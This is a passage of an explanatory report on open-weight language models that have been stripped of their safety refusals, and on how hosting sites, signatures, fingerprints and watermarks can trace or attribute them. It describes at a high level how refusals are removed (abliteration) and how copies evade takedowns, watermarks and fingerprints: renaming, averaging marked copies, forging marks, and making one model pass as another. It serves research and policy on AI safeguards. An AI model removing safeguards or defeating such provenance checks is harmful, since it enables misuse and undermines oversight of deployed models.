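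All of these copies remain if Hugging Face deletes the original, and they are about as useful to someone who wants harmful answers. In tests by Lin and colleagues, compressed models answered 68% of the harmful prompts, compared with 72% for the models they came from.

Removing the accounts that make copies might do more. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, whereas the originals come from more than 1,000 accounts, 61% of which published only one. But one of the three mostly converts ordinary models and has published more than 26,000 of them, so removing it would affect many harmless users. Another account's profile and models have disappeared from Hugging Face since 10a Labs collected its data, but 10a Labs reports that further copies of that account's 936 copies remain elsewhere.

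10a Labs also searched GitHub, a site for sharing program code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend a stripped model. The instructions for 43% of them mention Ollama and only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face, so many of the applications would probably keep working if Hugging Face removed the model.

10a Labs classed 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning that their developers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. It classed the rest as ambiguous. Lin and colleagues found a much lower share in an earlier set of 229 applications. Two security professionals reviewed these by hand and judged 14 (6%) to be malicious, all of them for sexual role-play or storytelling. They considered most of the others harmless. The share evidently depends heavily on how the researchers define "malicious". Neither figure shows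 how often people use the applications to cause harm.

### How image models return after a ban

*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) found 23,947 image generators, across eight sites, that their developers advertise for purposes the main hosting sites prohibit or restrict, mostly sexual images. These aren't necessarily stripped models, because a developer can train an image generator for such a purpose without removing any safeguard. But they spread in a similar way. About 41% were copies that one site had taken from another, so a model may still be available elsewhere after a host enforces its rules and removes it.

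Civitai, which hosted the most models, tightened its rules on 23 April 2025. The next day, many of its models appeared on an archive that collects models from other sites and has no published content policy. By May 2026 the archive listed 8,318 of the models in the study. Civitai had banned 997 of these (12%), but people could still download them through the archive.

Many of the archive's files are on Hugging Face, where they are hard to find by searching for labels. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 files to 942 Hugging Face repositories, 80% of which had no description or an empty one. In another 66 cases, developers had disguised a sensitive word in a model's name, for example by replacing a letter with a symbol.

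Four developers filled the descriptions of 12 of their own models with politically sensitive Chinese phrases to protect the models from being copied. If someone copied the description along with the model, the developer could find the copy with an ordinary web search, and a strictly moderated site might remove it automatically.

Wang and colleagues recommend that hosting sites share hashes of the models they remove. A site could then recognise an identical file under any name. This might work fairly well for image models, since an archive has little reason to alter the files it preserves. It would work less well for stripped language models, because most copies are compressed and compression changes the hash.

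### What labels leave out

All three counts of language models depend heavily on labels. Even Lin and colleagues, whose classifier can use other clues, found about nine in ten of their candidates by searching for words such as "uncensored". The counts therefore can't measure what share of all stripped models are labeled as such. If someone removes a model's refusals and publishes it under an ordinary name, it probably won't be included in any of them.

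Testing a random sample of unlabelled models would give a rough idea of how many have been stripped, but no such survey appears to exist. The sample would have to be large. If researchers tested 1,000 models and found no stripped ones, the true share could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%. That would be 3,000 in a million models, nearly as many as the originals that 10a Labs found.

A simple search finds thousands of the labeled models, and they stay online, so detection isn't what currently limits enforcement against them. In late April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives watched a demonstration of such models, after which Representative Andy Ogles said the software was available on "kind of the black market". WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* points out, however, that people can download both the models and the tools for making them from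 the public sites Hugging Face and GitHub.

Detection would matter more if hosts began removing every model labelled "uncensored". Publishers could respond by dropping the label, and hosts would then have to examine the models. But an unlabelled model is harder for its intended users to find, so publishers would have to advertise it elsewhere or accept a smaller audience.

### What testing every upload would take

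A lineage test could link an unlabelled upload to a known model family. It could also link a renamed or compressed copy to a model the host had already removed. Harmless derivatives would match too, so the host would also need to test whether a matching model still refuses harmful requests.

Lin and colleagues considered it infeasible to test every model on Hugging Face. The site had more than 700,000 language models in June 2024, and installing each one takes at least 10 minutes, so one machine would need over 13 years just to install them all.

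Testing only new uploads would be much more manageable. Sokhansanj put the number of models on Hugging Face at over 2 million in September 2025. Faisal (2026) reported in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that the site had 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026. The total therefore grew by no more than about 2,900 a day on average. Messenger's activation scan takes up to 40 seconds per model, so two data-centre graphics processors could scan that many each day. Sending each model 20 harmful requests takes another two to three minutes and would require about six more processors.

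The real cost would be higher, because these times come from models with at most 9 billion parameters and leave out some of the work of moving and converting files. In one common compressed format alone, Hugging Face has 226,310 repositories holding 2.56 petabytes, an average of about 11 gigabytes each. Still, many uploads aren't language models and wouldn't need the test, and a large company could probably afford to check the rest. Handling the many false positives would be harder.

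A security researcher has already scanned every public model repository on Hugging Face for malware. Faisal reports that the scan found it in five repositories. Hugging Face disabled all five, but a copy of one was still available on Ollama. Scanning for malware is easier than testing for missing refusals, because it doesn't require running the model.

### Hugging Face's rules and the case for hosting

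Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Lin and colleagues treat uploading an uncensored model as a violation. Stokel-Walker (2026) is more cautious about calling it one, because someone can remove a model's safeguards without designing it for any of those purposes. Stokel-Walker's article for the AI publication Transformer, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the site hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July 2026.

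Hugging Face relies largely on users to report problems. Lin and colleagues found that only 16.5% of the uncensored models they identified carried the site's "Not For All Audiences" label, which warns users but leaves the model online.

In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, that its developer had marketed as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Another stripped version by the same developer stayed up, although users have to accept conditions before they can download it. The developer's stated purpose doesn't fully explain the removal, because the site continued to host a different stripped GLM-5.3 described as "built for offensive cybersecurity". That model's creators claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and not others.

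These models can be quite capable. Stokel-Walker cites Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, in which the model wrote working attacks on known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request after Anthropic removed its safety restrictions.

People also have legitimate reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. Safety training can cause over-refusal, where a model turns down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A security professional may need attack code to test a company's own systems, and a doctor may ask about lethal doses. Lin and colleagues found 1,390 models intended for professional tasks such as coding, medicine and offensive security, where questions often involve sensitive knowledge and are more likely to trigger refusals.

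Safety researchers also use stripped models. Hurtado's test for missing refusals, for example, relied on 57 public ones. If hosts removed them all, researchers would have to make their own and would find it harder to tell whether a detection method worked on the models people publish.

*Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of Stokel-Walker's article, gives several views on whether these benefits justify hosting the models. The developer of one removal tool says most of the demand comes from legitimate research, but he has an interest in saying so, and the summary gives no supporting figures. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that the models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks, partly because nobody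 can control a model after its release.

Woodward also told Stokel-Walker that the models are "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he considers offering the finished models to everyone a separate problem. His argument is strongest for people who lack the skill or patience to modify a model, and it is weaker now that a single command can remove the safeguards.

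Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make abliteration possible, wants a middle way between models that only their developers control and models with almost no restrictions. A host could, for instance, keep stripped models available but require users to identify themselves and accept conditions. These requirements would have little effect unless they also applied to copies. Sokhansanj notes that third parties who republish a model on Hugging Face may not require a login, even if the original publisher did.

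## Signed records, download logs and individually marked copies

The tests described so far reconstruct a model's history from the model itself. Publishers and hosting sites can instead record at the time which files a publisher released, which model they came from and who downloaded them. Such records can definitively answer questions for which a statistical test can only give an estimate, but keeping them is mostly voluntary.

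### From release to verification

Model signing applies the method software companies already use to sign programs to AI models. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains the general approach. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format from the Open Source Security Foundation. The process has four steps.

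1. *List the files.* A release usually has separate files for the weights, the settings and the tokenizer. The publisher computes a cryptographic hash of each file and puts all the hashes in one document, the manifest.
2. *Sign the list.* The publisher uses a private key to produce a signature for the manifest, which anyone can check with the matching public key. The signature goes in a separate file, so signing doesn't alter the model.
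3. *Log the signature.* This step applies to publishers who use the signing service Sigstore. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the publisher proves its identity through an existing login and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a public log.
4. *Verify the download.* The recipient checks that the signature belongs to the expected publisher, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest. A single mismatch means that the model fails.

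A hosting site that swaps in a different file can't forge the publisher's signature, so verification fails. A rogue employee might sign a doctored model in the company's name, but the company can check the public log for signatures it didn't authorise. But the log doesn't show how a file reached its users. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that a signed file has the same signature on every site that distributes it.

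According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Checking signatures seems to be less common than signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that companies still have to enforce verification by hand when they download a model to run, although Sigstore has an add-on that checks signatures before a model starts.

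### What a hash can't explain

A signed hash is close to perfect tamper evidence for an honest recipient who wants the publisher's exact file, because nobody knows a practical way to alter a file and keep its hash. But a model stripped of its safeguards, a hospital's fine-tune and an incomplete download all fail the hash check in the same way, so the check doesn't show what changed, who changed it or why.

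CoSAI recommends that anyone who fine-tunes, distils or quantizes a model sign the result, so that the signatures form a chain. Someone who publishes "uncensored" models can add a signature as valid as Meta's. That signature would help identify the publisher, because it ties the model to an account, but only if the publisher chose to sign.

Harmless conversion breaks the chain of signed records more often than tampering does. People who run models on their own computers typically download a quantized copy, often made by a third party, and its hash doesn't match the original's. The third party can sign the copy, but the signature doesn't show that the conversion was faithful. To check that, a recipient would have to repeat the conversion and compare hashes.

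*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of quantized models on Hugging Face in August 2026. None recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion exactly, although the original weights and other inputs were available for as many as 148.

Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories whose publisher had disclosed more than most. They matched only one file exactly by following the published description. After they added two missing details, seven matched on a standard PC processor. One detail was which parts of the model the publisher had stored at higher precision. The other was a compiler setting that determines whether the computer rounds a × b + c only at the end or also after the multiplication. This tiny difference can change the scale that the program chooses for a block of weights, and therefore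 the stored file.

A mismatch therefore doesn't show that anyone tampered with a quantized model. In simulations by Liu and Tsai, someone could slightly alter up to about 0.2% of the weights, chosen at random, without the changes standing out from the innocent differences. If everyone used the same compiler setting, most of this ambiguity would disappear, and in their test the setting had no measurable effect on the model's quality. Even then, an exact match would show only that nobody tampered with the model during conversion. If someone had stripped the source model first, the quantized copy would reproduce the stripped version.

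### Declared parents and Cisco's kit

Publishers on Hugging Face can name the model that a new one derives from, but Horwitz and colleagues found that many don't. Cisco notes that often nobody verifies the claims of those who do. A publisher can say that it trained a model from scratch when it only modified someone else's. Standard formats for listing a model's ancestors don't solve this because, as Sharif observes in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, they provide no cryptographic verification.

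In April 2026 Cisco released the *Model Provenance Kit*, a free tool for checking such claims. It first compares two models' configuration files, which describe their architecture. If these match closely enough, it classifies the models as related without comparing their weights. Otherwise it computes five measures of similarity between the weights, such as how the models' representations of different words relate to one another, and combines them into a score between 0 and 1. The tool can also compare one model with a database of about 150 well-known base models.

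Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models, about half of them related. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) gives 98.1% precision and 94.6% recall, or one false match and three missed related pairs. These figures are probably optimistic because, according to the kit's documentation, Cisco used a benchmark of 111 pairs, apparently the same one, to weight the kit's five measures.

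The first stage is a more serious weakness. Cisco defines provenance as a causal chain connecting two models' weights, and excludes shared architecture. Yet according to the documentation, the kit returns "Confirmed Match" when only the architecture matches. The two Pythia models that gave a misleading result in the agreement test have the same design but were trained separately, so the kit would presumably confirm them as related. It did correctly separate Llama 2 from OpenLLaMA, an independent reproduction. The weight tests by Zhu and colleagues are a safer basis for an accusation of copying, since they don't use the configuration file and they give a p-value.

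Fingerprints can still show whether declarations are broadly truthful. In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) used the kit's weight measures on NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which NVIDIA says it built from Alibaba's Qwen. For each of 22 Nemotron models declared as Qwen-based, they looked at the 15 most similar models in a catalogue of 184. On average, 20.9% of these were Qwen models, compared with 12.0% of the catalogue. For Nemotron models built from Llama, the Qwen share was zero. The pattern agrees with NVIDIA's declarations, but about three of the nearest 15 were Qwen models where chance would give about two, and that difference is too small to settle a dispute over any one model. Comparing a model directly with its declared parent should give a clearer answer.

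### Proving how a model was trained

A publisher can also sign statements about how it trained a model, but recipients have to trust that they are true. Proof-of-training methods aim to let recipients check them. In a typical design, the publisher releases hashes of the training data and the finished weights, then produces a zero-knowledge proof that the stated training procedure produced those weights from that data. The proof does not reveal the data.

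According to Casper and colleagues, a developer could use this to prove that it left out a certain kind of harmful data or applied a particular safety procedure. It might also help when a model loses its refusals by accident. A company whose medical model had stopped refusing could prove that it trained the model only on the data it declared. If that data was harmless, this would be good evidence that the company hadn't removed the refusals deliberately.

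A proof of training has to cover the calculations made during training, and Casper and colleagues describe the computation this requires as prohibitive for models with billions of parameters and trillions of training examples. Somebody would also have to issue, store and check the certificates. Current methods mostly verify simple facts, such as whether the training data included a particular item, and many safety procedures are hard to state precisely enough to prove. Casper and colleagues therefore expect proofs of training to be useful for safety only in niche applications. Short fine-tuning runs might be one, since they involve far less computation, but someone deliberately removing safeguards would have no reason to produce a proof.

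### Public and gated downloads

None of these records identifies a person who downloads a model and misuses it. Everyone who downloads a public release receives the same bits, so a mark in the weights can show that a suspect model came from that release, but not which downloader it came from.

Gated downloads reduce the number of possible sources of a leak. The publisher or hosting site requires people to identify themselves and accept conditions, and logs who received the model. Meta released its first LLaMA model this way, to approved researchers only, and it appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent within days. If all the recipients have identical copies, investigators can use the log to list suspects but not to determine which of them leaked the model. The log also omits anyone who got the model from a recipient instead of the official source.

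Mistral traced the Miqu-70B leak to "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer, but its statement doesn't show whether it identified the employee from a mark, a log or a confession.

### A different mark in every copy

A developer can make the log more useful by giving each recipient a slightly different model. Until recently, this usually meant training every copy separately. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) introduces PPMoE, which avoids this separate training for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router picks a few experts for each token.

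1. *Assign a code.* Each licensee gets a code of 16 symbols, and each symbol has four possible values. This allows 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, different codes.
2. *Choose triggers and experts.* For each of the 16 positions, the owner picks a secret string of characters, the trigger, and four seldom-used experts, one for each value.
3. *Train the parts.* The owner trains 64 adapters, which are small sets of changes to the weights, one for each value at each position. The adapter for value 2 at position 5 makes the router choose the expert for "2" when a prompt begins with the fifth trigger. Otherwise it should have almost no effect.
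4. *Assemble the copy.* The owner adds the 16 adapters that spell the licensee's code to the original weights.

The last step can be written as

W_u = W + Σ Δ(i, wᵢ)

where W is a matrix in the original model, wᵢ is the value at position i of licensee u's code, and Δ(i, wᵢ) is the corresponding adapter. For two of the smaller models tested, training the adapters took between one and two hours or so on a single graphics processor, and assembling a copy took at most 3.2 seconds on a desktop computer.

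If a copy leaks, the owner can subtract the original weights from the leaked ones and calculate how much of each adapter the difference contains. In an intact copy, the amount is almost exactly 1 for the 16 adapters used and 0 for the rest. If the copy is available only through an API, the owner sends prompts that begin with the triggers and works out which code best fits the responses. Using 128 prompts and only the returned text, Liu and colleagues recovered the complete code in 234 of 240 tests. With access to the weights, they identified every copy they tested, even with 10,000 licensees. The mark also largely survived quantization to 4 bits and 300 steps of fine-tuning.

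Several licensees might average the weights of their copies to blur the marks. If two licensees do this, and one has value 0 at position 5 while the other has value 2, the averaged model contains half of each adapter, so the owner can see that the group includes both values. Many pairs of licensees would fit that one position, but usually only one pair fits all 16. Two different groups are more likely to leave the same pattern as the group or the total number of licensees grows. If that happens, the owner makes no accusation.

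The table gives the largest group size at which Liu and colleagues identified every member in every trial. The number in brackets is the largest size at which they identified at least one member in every trial.

| Code | Adapters to train | 100 licensees | 1,000 licensees | 10,000 licensees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 symbols, 4 values | 32 | 5 (8) | 2 (3) | 0 (0) |
| 16 symbols, 4 values | 64 | 20 (30) | 8 (8) | 5 (5) |
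| 12 symbols, 16 values | 192 | 64 (100) | 50 (64) | 20 (20) |

These results cover only averaging. Two licensees could instead subtract one copy from the other to find where the marks differ, then try to remove those parts of the weights. Liu and colleagues did not test this attack, which seems more natural for someone who already has two copies.

### What individual marks cost

Marked copies kept 96.9% of the original models' accuracy on average, but the loss was uneven. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's score on a reading test fell from 45.7% to 38.3%.

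The larger drawback of PPMoE is that the original weights have to stay secret, so, like OpenStamp, it can't protect a model that is already public. Liu and colleagues also assume that a thief lacks the resources for large-scale distillation.

The owner would have to restrict redistribution too. Much of the open-model ecosystem depends on volunteers who convert models and post the results. If a licensee did this with a marked copy, everyone who downloaded the conversion would have that licensee's mark, and an investigation of any of them would lead back to the licensee. Individual marks also conflict with public signing. Each copy has its own hash, so users can't compare their files with one another or with a single published manifest, and researchers repeating an experiment would be using slightly different models.

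Individually marked copies raise a privacy problem because the owner needs a register that links people to copies. Anyone with the register and the triggers can query a public service and learn whose copy it runs, even if the operator has broken no rule and would prefer to stay anonymous. The mark also can't show whether the registered person leaked the model or had it stolen.

These drawbacks are easier to accept when a company already restricts access, for example when it lends an unreleased model to a few dozen testers. For a model like gpt-oss-120b, which has millions of monthly downloads, marking each copy individually would mean giving up most of what makes the release open.

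### When a missing record means something

Developers of popular open models say little about any of these measures. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports and model cards for six image and video generators and ten widely downloaded language model families released in 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 and gpt-oss. None of these documents mentioned provenance techniques, though those for six of the ten language model families at least briefly described filtering or curating training data for safety.

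Casper and colleagues caution that a developer may use a technique without reporting it. Their discussion of provenance also covers watermarks, lineage inference and proofs of training, so it may have missed signing. For instance, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano is among the ten, although NVIDIA was already signing the models in its own catalogue. Casper and colleagues selected models by downloads up to October 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the survey for later releases. The closest thing to an update is Liu and Tsai's August 2026 sample, which suggests that records were still sparse, at least for quantized copies.

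Changes are easy to hide when most models come with few records. Someone who has removed a model's safeguards can publish it without a signature, the name of its parent model or proof of training, and it will look like many legitimate uploads. Suppose that every model with secretly removed safeguards lacks a signature, but so do 95% of legitimate models. The odds that a model's safeguards have been removed then rise by a factor of only 1.05 if it has no signature. If only 5% of legitimate models lacked a signature, the odds would rise by a factor of 20.

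Signatures would become that common only if unsigned models were at a disadvantage. CoSAI recommends that organisations decide which publishers they trust and check every model against that policy before running it. Organisations that did this would reject an unsigned model, whatever its publisher's reasons for not signing. Hosting sites could refuse uploads whose declared parent fails a lineage test, and a licence or law could require records. But someone who strips a model and runs it at home doesn't have to show anyone a record.

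## False matches, forged marks and the standard of proof

A detection can point to an innocent developer by chance or because somebody arranged the match. False-positive rates measure only chance matches, and even a very low rate can produce many false accusations when nearly all the models tested come from innocent developers.

Suppose a provider uses WM-Basin to test 10,000 models, 100 of which were trained on its answers. With a one-token window, Chang and colleagues found a 79% detection rate and a 0.1% false positive rate. At those rates, the provider would correctly flag 79 models and wrongly flag about 10 of the other 9,900, so 89% of its flags would be right. The three-token window lowered detection to 45%, so the provider would correctly flag 45 models and still wrongly flag about 10, making 82% of its flags right. If only one of the 10,000 models had been trained on the provider's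 answers, more than 90% of the flags would be wrong.

The general rule is

odds after a match = odds before × (detection rate / false-positive rate)

With the one-token window, the ratio is 0.79/0.001, or 790. A model picked from the 10,000 starts with odds of 1 to 99, and a match raises them to about 8 to 1. If account records had already made copying as likely as not, the same match would raise the odds to 790 to 1. In an ordinary US civil case, the plaintiff must show that a claim is more likely true than false. This match would meet that standard if the other evidence already put the chance of copying above about one in 800. For the match to raise the chance to 99%, it would have to be about 11% beforehand.

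Mass scanning is the worst case because the scan is the only reason to suspect anyone. If a hosting site scanned two million unrelated models with a 0.1% false-match rate, it would get about 2,000 false flags per reference model. With 150 reference models, roughly the number in Cisco's database, it would get about 300,000.

A stricter threshold reduces false flags but misses more true matches. In a set of 10,000 passages, 100 of them from a model with MarkTune's watermark, a 1% false-positive rate would give 96 correct flags and 99 false ones, while a 0.01% rate would give 80 correct flags and 1 false one. A scan of two million models would need a false-positive rate of one in two million to keep the expected number of false flags to one. WM-Basin would need about two million decoy keys to reach that rate, which is impractical. Comparing weights largely avoids this trade-off, because the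 p-values for related models are usually so small that even a very strict threshold misses almost none of them.

### Whether anyone knows the error rate

US federal courts assess scientific evidence using the Daubert criteria, named after a 1993 Supreme Court case. A judge considers whether the method can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, whether its error rate is known, whether standards govern its use, and whether experts generally accept it. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) applies these criteria to three text watermarks: the green list, a variant with one fixed green list, and an open-source version of SynthID-Text. It concludes that none satisfies more than two of the five.

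The error rate was the main problem. With 30 marked texts per method, the detectors missed 70%, 83% and 80%, respectively, before anyone altered the texts. For SynthID-Text, the detector classed the misses as uncertain. The test was small, and its results differ greatly from an earlier comparison that Tamim and Khan cite, in which 99.8% of unaltered SynthID-Text passages were detectable. That comparison also found that, under one kind of attack, detection of the green list was 86% with one language model and 33% with another. An expert witness therefore can't assume that an error rate from a published study applies to the text in dispute.

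False positives matter more to the accused than misses. The SynthID-Text detector flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts, or 5.4%. The two green-list detectors flagged none of 237, but their true rate could still be as high as 1.6%. Supporting a claimed rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 unmarked texts with no false flags. WM-Basin and the exact weight test have an advantage because their false-positive rates follow from how the tests work rather than from a sample of innocent cases.

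### How an accuser could fabricate a match

A p-value of one in a billion is weak evidence of copying if there is a 1% chance that somebody arranged the match. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed how a dishonest accuser could arrange a match with image classifiers. In a typical ownership scheme, the owner registers a set of images with wrong labels that only its model and copies of it should give. A judge then runs the images through the suspect model and counts the matching labels.

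The judge trusts the accuser to have chosen the images honestly, but a dishonest accuser can register images with small alterations that lead most models trained for the same task to make the same mistake. Independent models then produce a false match.

In one scheme, independent models gave at most 10% of an honest owner's labels and copies gave at least 48%, so a judge might set the threshold halfway, at 29%. When the accuser fabricated the images, an independent model with a different design and training data gave 94% of the accuser's labels. Liu and colleagues exceeded the halfway threshold in all six schemes they tested, and the stricter threshold based on copies in all but one. They could also have claimed ownership of Amazon's commercial face-analysis service, Rekognition, which gave 68% of their labels. The accuser doesn't need a good model, since one with 75% accuracy was enough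 to claim one with 86%.

*FIT-Print* (2025) found that three other fingerprinting methods were open to false claims. A false claim about a language model might use prompts that happen to draw the same strange answer from many models.

An accuser could also fabricate a match in the weights. The exact test by Zhu and colleagues guards against false matches only if the accuser trained its own model, A, independently of the suspect model, B. Once B is public, a dishonest accuser could take an unrelated model, rearrange its hidden units to line up with B's, and present it as the original, and the exact test would find a match. Their second test ignores the order of the units, so it should resist this. But neither test would expose an accuser who had made A from B and claimed the reverse.

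### Registering evidence in advance

A developer can guard against suspicion of forgery by publishing a dated commitment before release. The commitment is a hash of the model's weights, the secret key and the developer's name, which reveals none of them but prevents the developer from changing them afterwards. Under the rule proposed in *DAWN* (2019), the model with the earliest published commitment counts as the original. An accuser who had to commit to their own model, A, before the accused model, B, came out couldn't rearrange A to match B or derive A from B.

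The commitment also has to cover a fixed, small number of keys. Someone who registered 1,000 keys and later revealed only the best match would get a p-value of about 0.001 by chance.

Early registration doesn't stop every false claim. Liu and colleagues prepared their images without access to the models they later claimed, so they could have registered the images before those models existed. *RAFP* (2025) describes another attack that works despite early registration. The accuser registers a secret prompt and answer, then plants the pair in web pages that developers are likely to collect as training data. If a model learns the pair, the accuser has a dated claim to that model. Longer answers take more planted text to learn, so a scheme that requires them would make this attack harder.

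A different remedy limits which marks an accuser can claim. In an early method for marking weights, the owner extracts a message by multiplying a list of averaged weights, w, by a secret key matrix, K, and reading each positive result as 1 and each negative one as 0. Anyone with the weights can forge such a mark by picking a message and calculating a key that produces it. Yao, Song and Jin (2025), in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, present NeuralMark, which requires the message b to be a hash of the key:

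b = H(K)

Any adjustment to K now changes the required message unpredictably, so the forger can only guess. With 256 bits and a threshold of 226 matches, each guess has less than one chance in 2¹²⁸ of succeeding. In the experiments, forged marks matched about 49% of the bits in NeuralMark, which is consistent with random guessing. They matched 100% in two older methods. Yao and colleagues tested only image models and two versions of GPT-2.

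The hash also determines which weights carry the message, so a thief who adds a second mark mostly changes different weights and leaves the first mark intact. The thief's model then carries both marks, while the owner can produce a version with only the first. This still doesn't prove that the owner made the model, because someone could add a mark to an unmarked public model and claim to have made it. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* acknowledges this and says that an ownership claim normally needs other evidence, such as training-data records, computing logs or electricity bills.

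An independent judge can catch some of the remaining false claims. Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge train several unrelated models and reject any claim that also matches those. For large language models, the judge would probably have to use existing models with separate origins, since training new ones would cost too much. The judge could also choose the test inputs, so that the accuser can't rig them.

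### Copying a mark to frame someone

A forger can also use a watermark to implicate the developer who embedded it. Tamim and Khan report that researchers have demonstrated attacks that forge green-list and SynthID-Text watermarks, as well as attacks that remove them. A forger may not need such an attack. If a watermark survives light editing, someone can ask a model for harmless text and change a few words to make it defamatory without removing the mark.

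The same can happen with whole models. Someone could train a harmful model on a developer's marked answers, and a test of its text would then point to that developer. Someone could also make a rival look like a copier by posting large amounts of marked text where the rival collects training data, though the mark would transfer only if the rival trained on enough of it.

Behavioural fingerprints can also be imitated. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) shows how a hosting company could sell a cheap model as an expensive one. Its method, GhostPrint, lets one model pass as another while remaining useful. The attack exploits the limited number of questions a customer can afford to ask, and it can adapt as those questions change.

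Weights are harder to fake this way, since a true match requires a real copy. But anyone can strip the signature from a copy and upload it under another company's name, so the name on the page is not evidence against that company. The missing signature doesn't prove the company innocent either, because the company could have removed it.

### Secret detectors and public ones

If a developer keeps its key secret, the accused can't check whether the detector works or whether the developer ran it honestly. If the developer reveals the key, others can use it to remove or forge the mark. *PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) describes how a lawsuit could expose the key, with a court asking for proof, the developer handing over the key, and the key then leaking.

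One solution is a trusted examiner. In *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), an authority receives the mark in confidence, checks a digital signature that ties it to the owner, and tests the suspect model. Everyone has to trust the authority's honesty and security. With WM-Basin, a court could reduce the need for trust by giving the examiner 1,000 keys without saying which one is real, as in a police line-up.

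PVMark, proposed by Duan and colleagues, uses a zero-knowledge proof instead. The developer commits to its key, then proves that it ran the detector correctly with that key, without revealing the key. Anyone can check the proof. For a green-list watermark, the proof covers the hash that classifies each token as green or not, the comparison with the cutoff, and the final count. To reduce the computation required, PVMark replaces the watermark's usual random-number generator with a hash function, so a provider would probably have to adopt PVMark before marking any text.

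Similar proofs exist for marks in models. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) reports that one system, ZKROWNN, produces a proof of about 128 bytes that anyone can check in under a second. But *ZKROWNN* (2023) assumes that the accuser follows the rules. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the calculation was correct, so an accuser who rigged the test inputs could still produce a valid proof. The accused could reasonably ask for more, such as a commitment dated before the suspect model's release and the same proof for several unrelated models.

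Comparing two public models' weights involves no secret, so both sides can run the test themselves. This makes it the easiest of these methods to defend in a dispute.

### From a match to a culprit

Even a genuine match answers only part of an accusation. The table shows what detection can contribute to each part.

| What the accuser has to show | What detection can establish | What else is needed |
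|---|---|---|
| Shared origin | The models share starting weights, or one learned from marked text | Dated records of which came first, and of how the developer got any marked text |
| Tampering | The suspect has lost a refusal signal that its parent had | The correct parent version, and training data or other evidence against accidental loss |
| Identity | Usually nothing, unless each recipient had an individually marked copy | Account records, signatures or download logs, and evidence that nobody stole the account or copy |
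| Intent | Little, though a narrow edit that mainly removes refusals is suggestive | Messages, the publisher's description or a pattern of conduct |

If an accusation has four parts and each is 90% likely given the ones before it, the whole accusation is only about 66% likely. Practically certain evidence of shared origin would raise that to about 73%, so a smaller p-value can't make up for weak evidence of who acted or why.

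Anthropic's accusations of distillation give examples of the other evidence. TechInformed reports that Anthropic linked one campaign to Moonshot partly because details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Such behaviour suggests a deliberate effort to copy Claude, and a watermark in the finished model could not show that intent.

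No published court or arbitration decision appears to have weighed a statistical model fingerprint or a planted mark. The closest is a Chinese case about a filter that turns faces into comic characters. Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, launched its filter in June 2020, and Yiruike released a similar one seven weeks later. According to National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025), the court found the two models "highly identical" in architecture and in the data of their convolutional layers, which process the image. In March 2025 it upheld a ruling against Yiruike for unfair competition.

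China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* reports that, besides similarity, the court considered whether Yiruike could have accessed Douyin's model and whether there was evidence of independent development. The court found direct copying "highly probable" and held Yiruike responsible for failing to produce evidence to the contrary.

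*Who Owns the Output?* (2025) describes how Getty Images, in its cases against the image-generator company Stability AI, pointed to its own visible watermark in generated images as evidence that the company had trained on its photographs. This related kind of evidence concerns the origin of training data, not of a model, and a judge can see the watermark without a statistical test.

The reasoning in the Douyin case would suit a lineage test well, since a very small p-value could support the parameter comparison while other evidence addressed access and independent work. It also puts pressure on the accused to keep records. A large company can usually answer a false match with its training logs, but a hobbyist who kept none might struggle to answer one.

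## What licences, hosting rules and laws can do with the evidence

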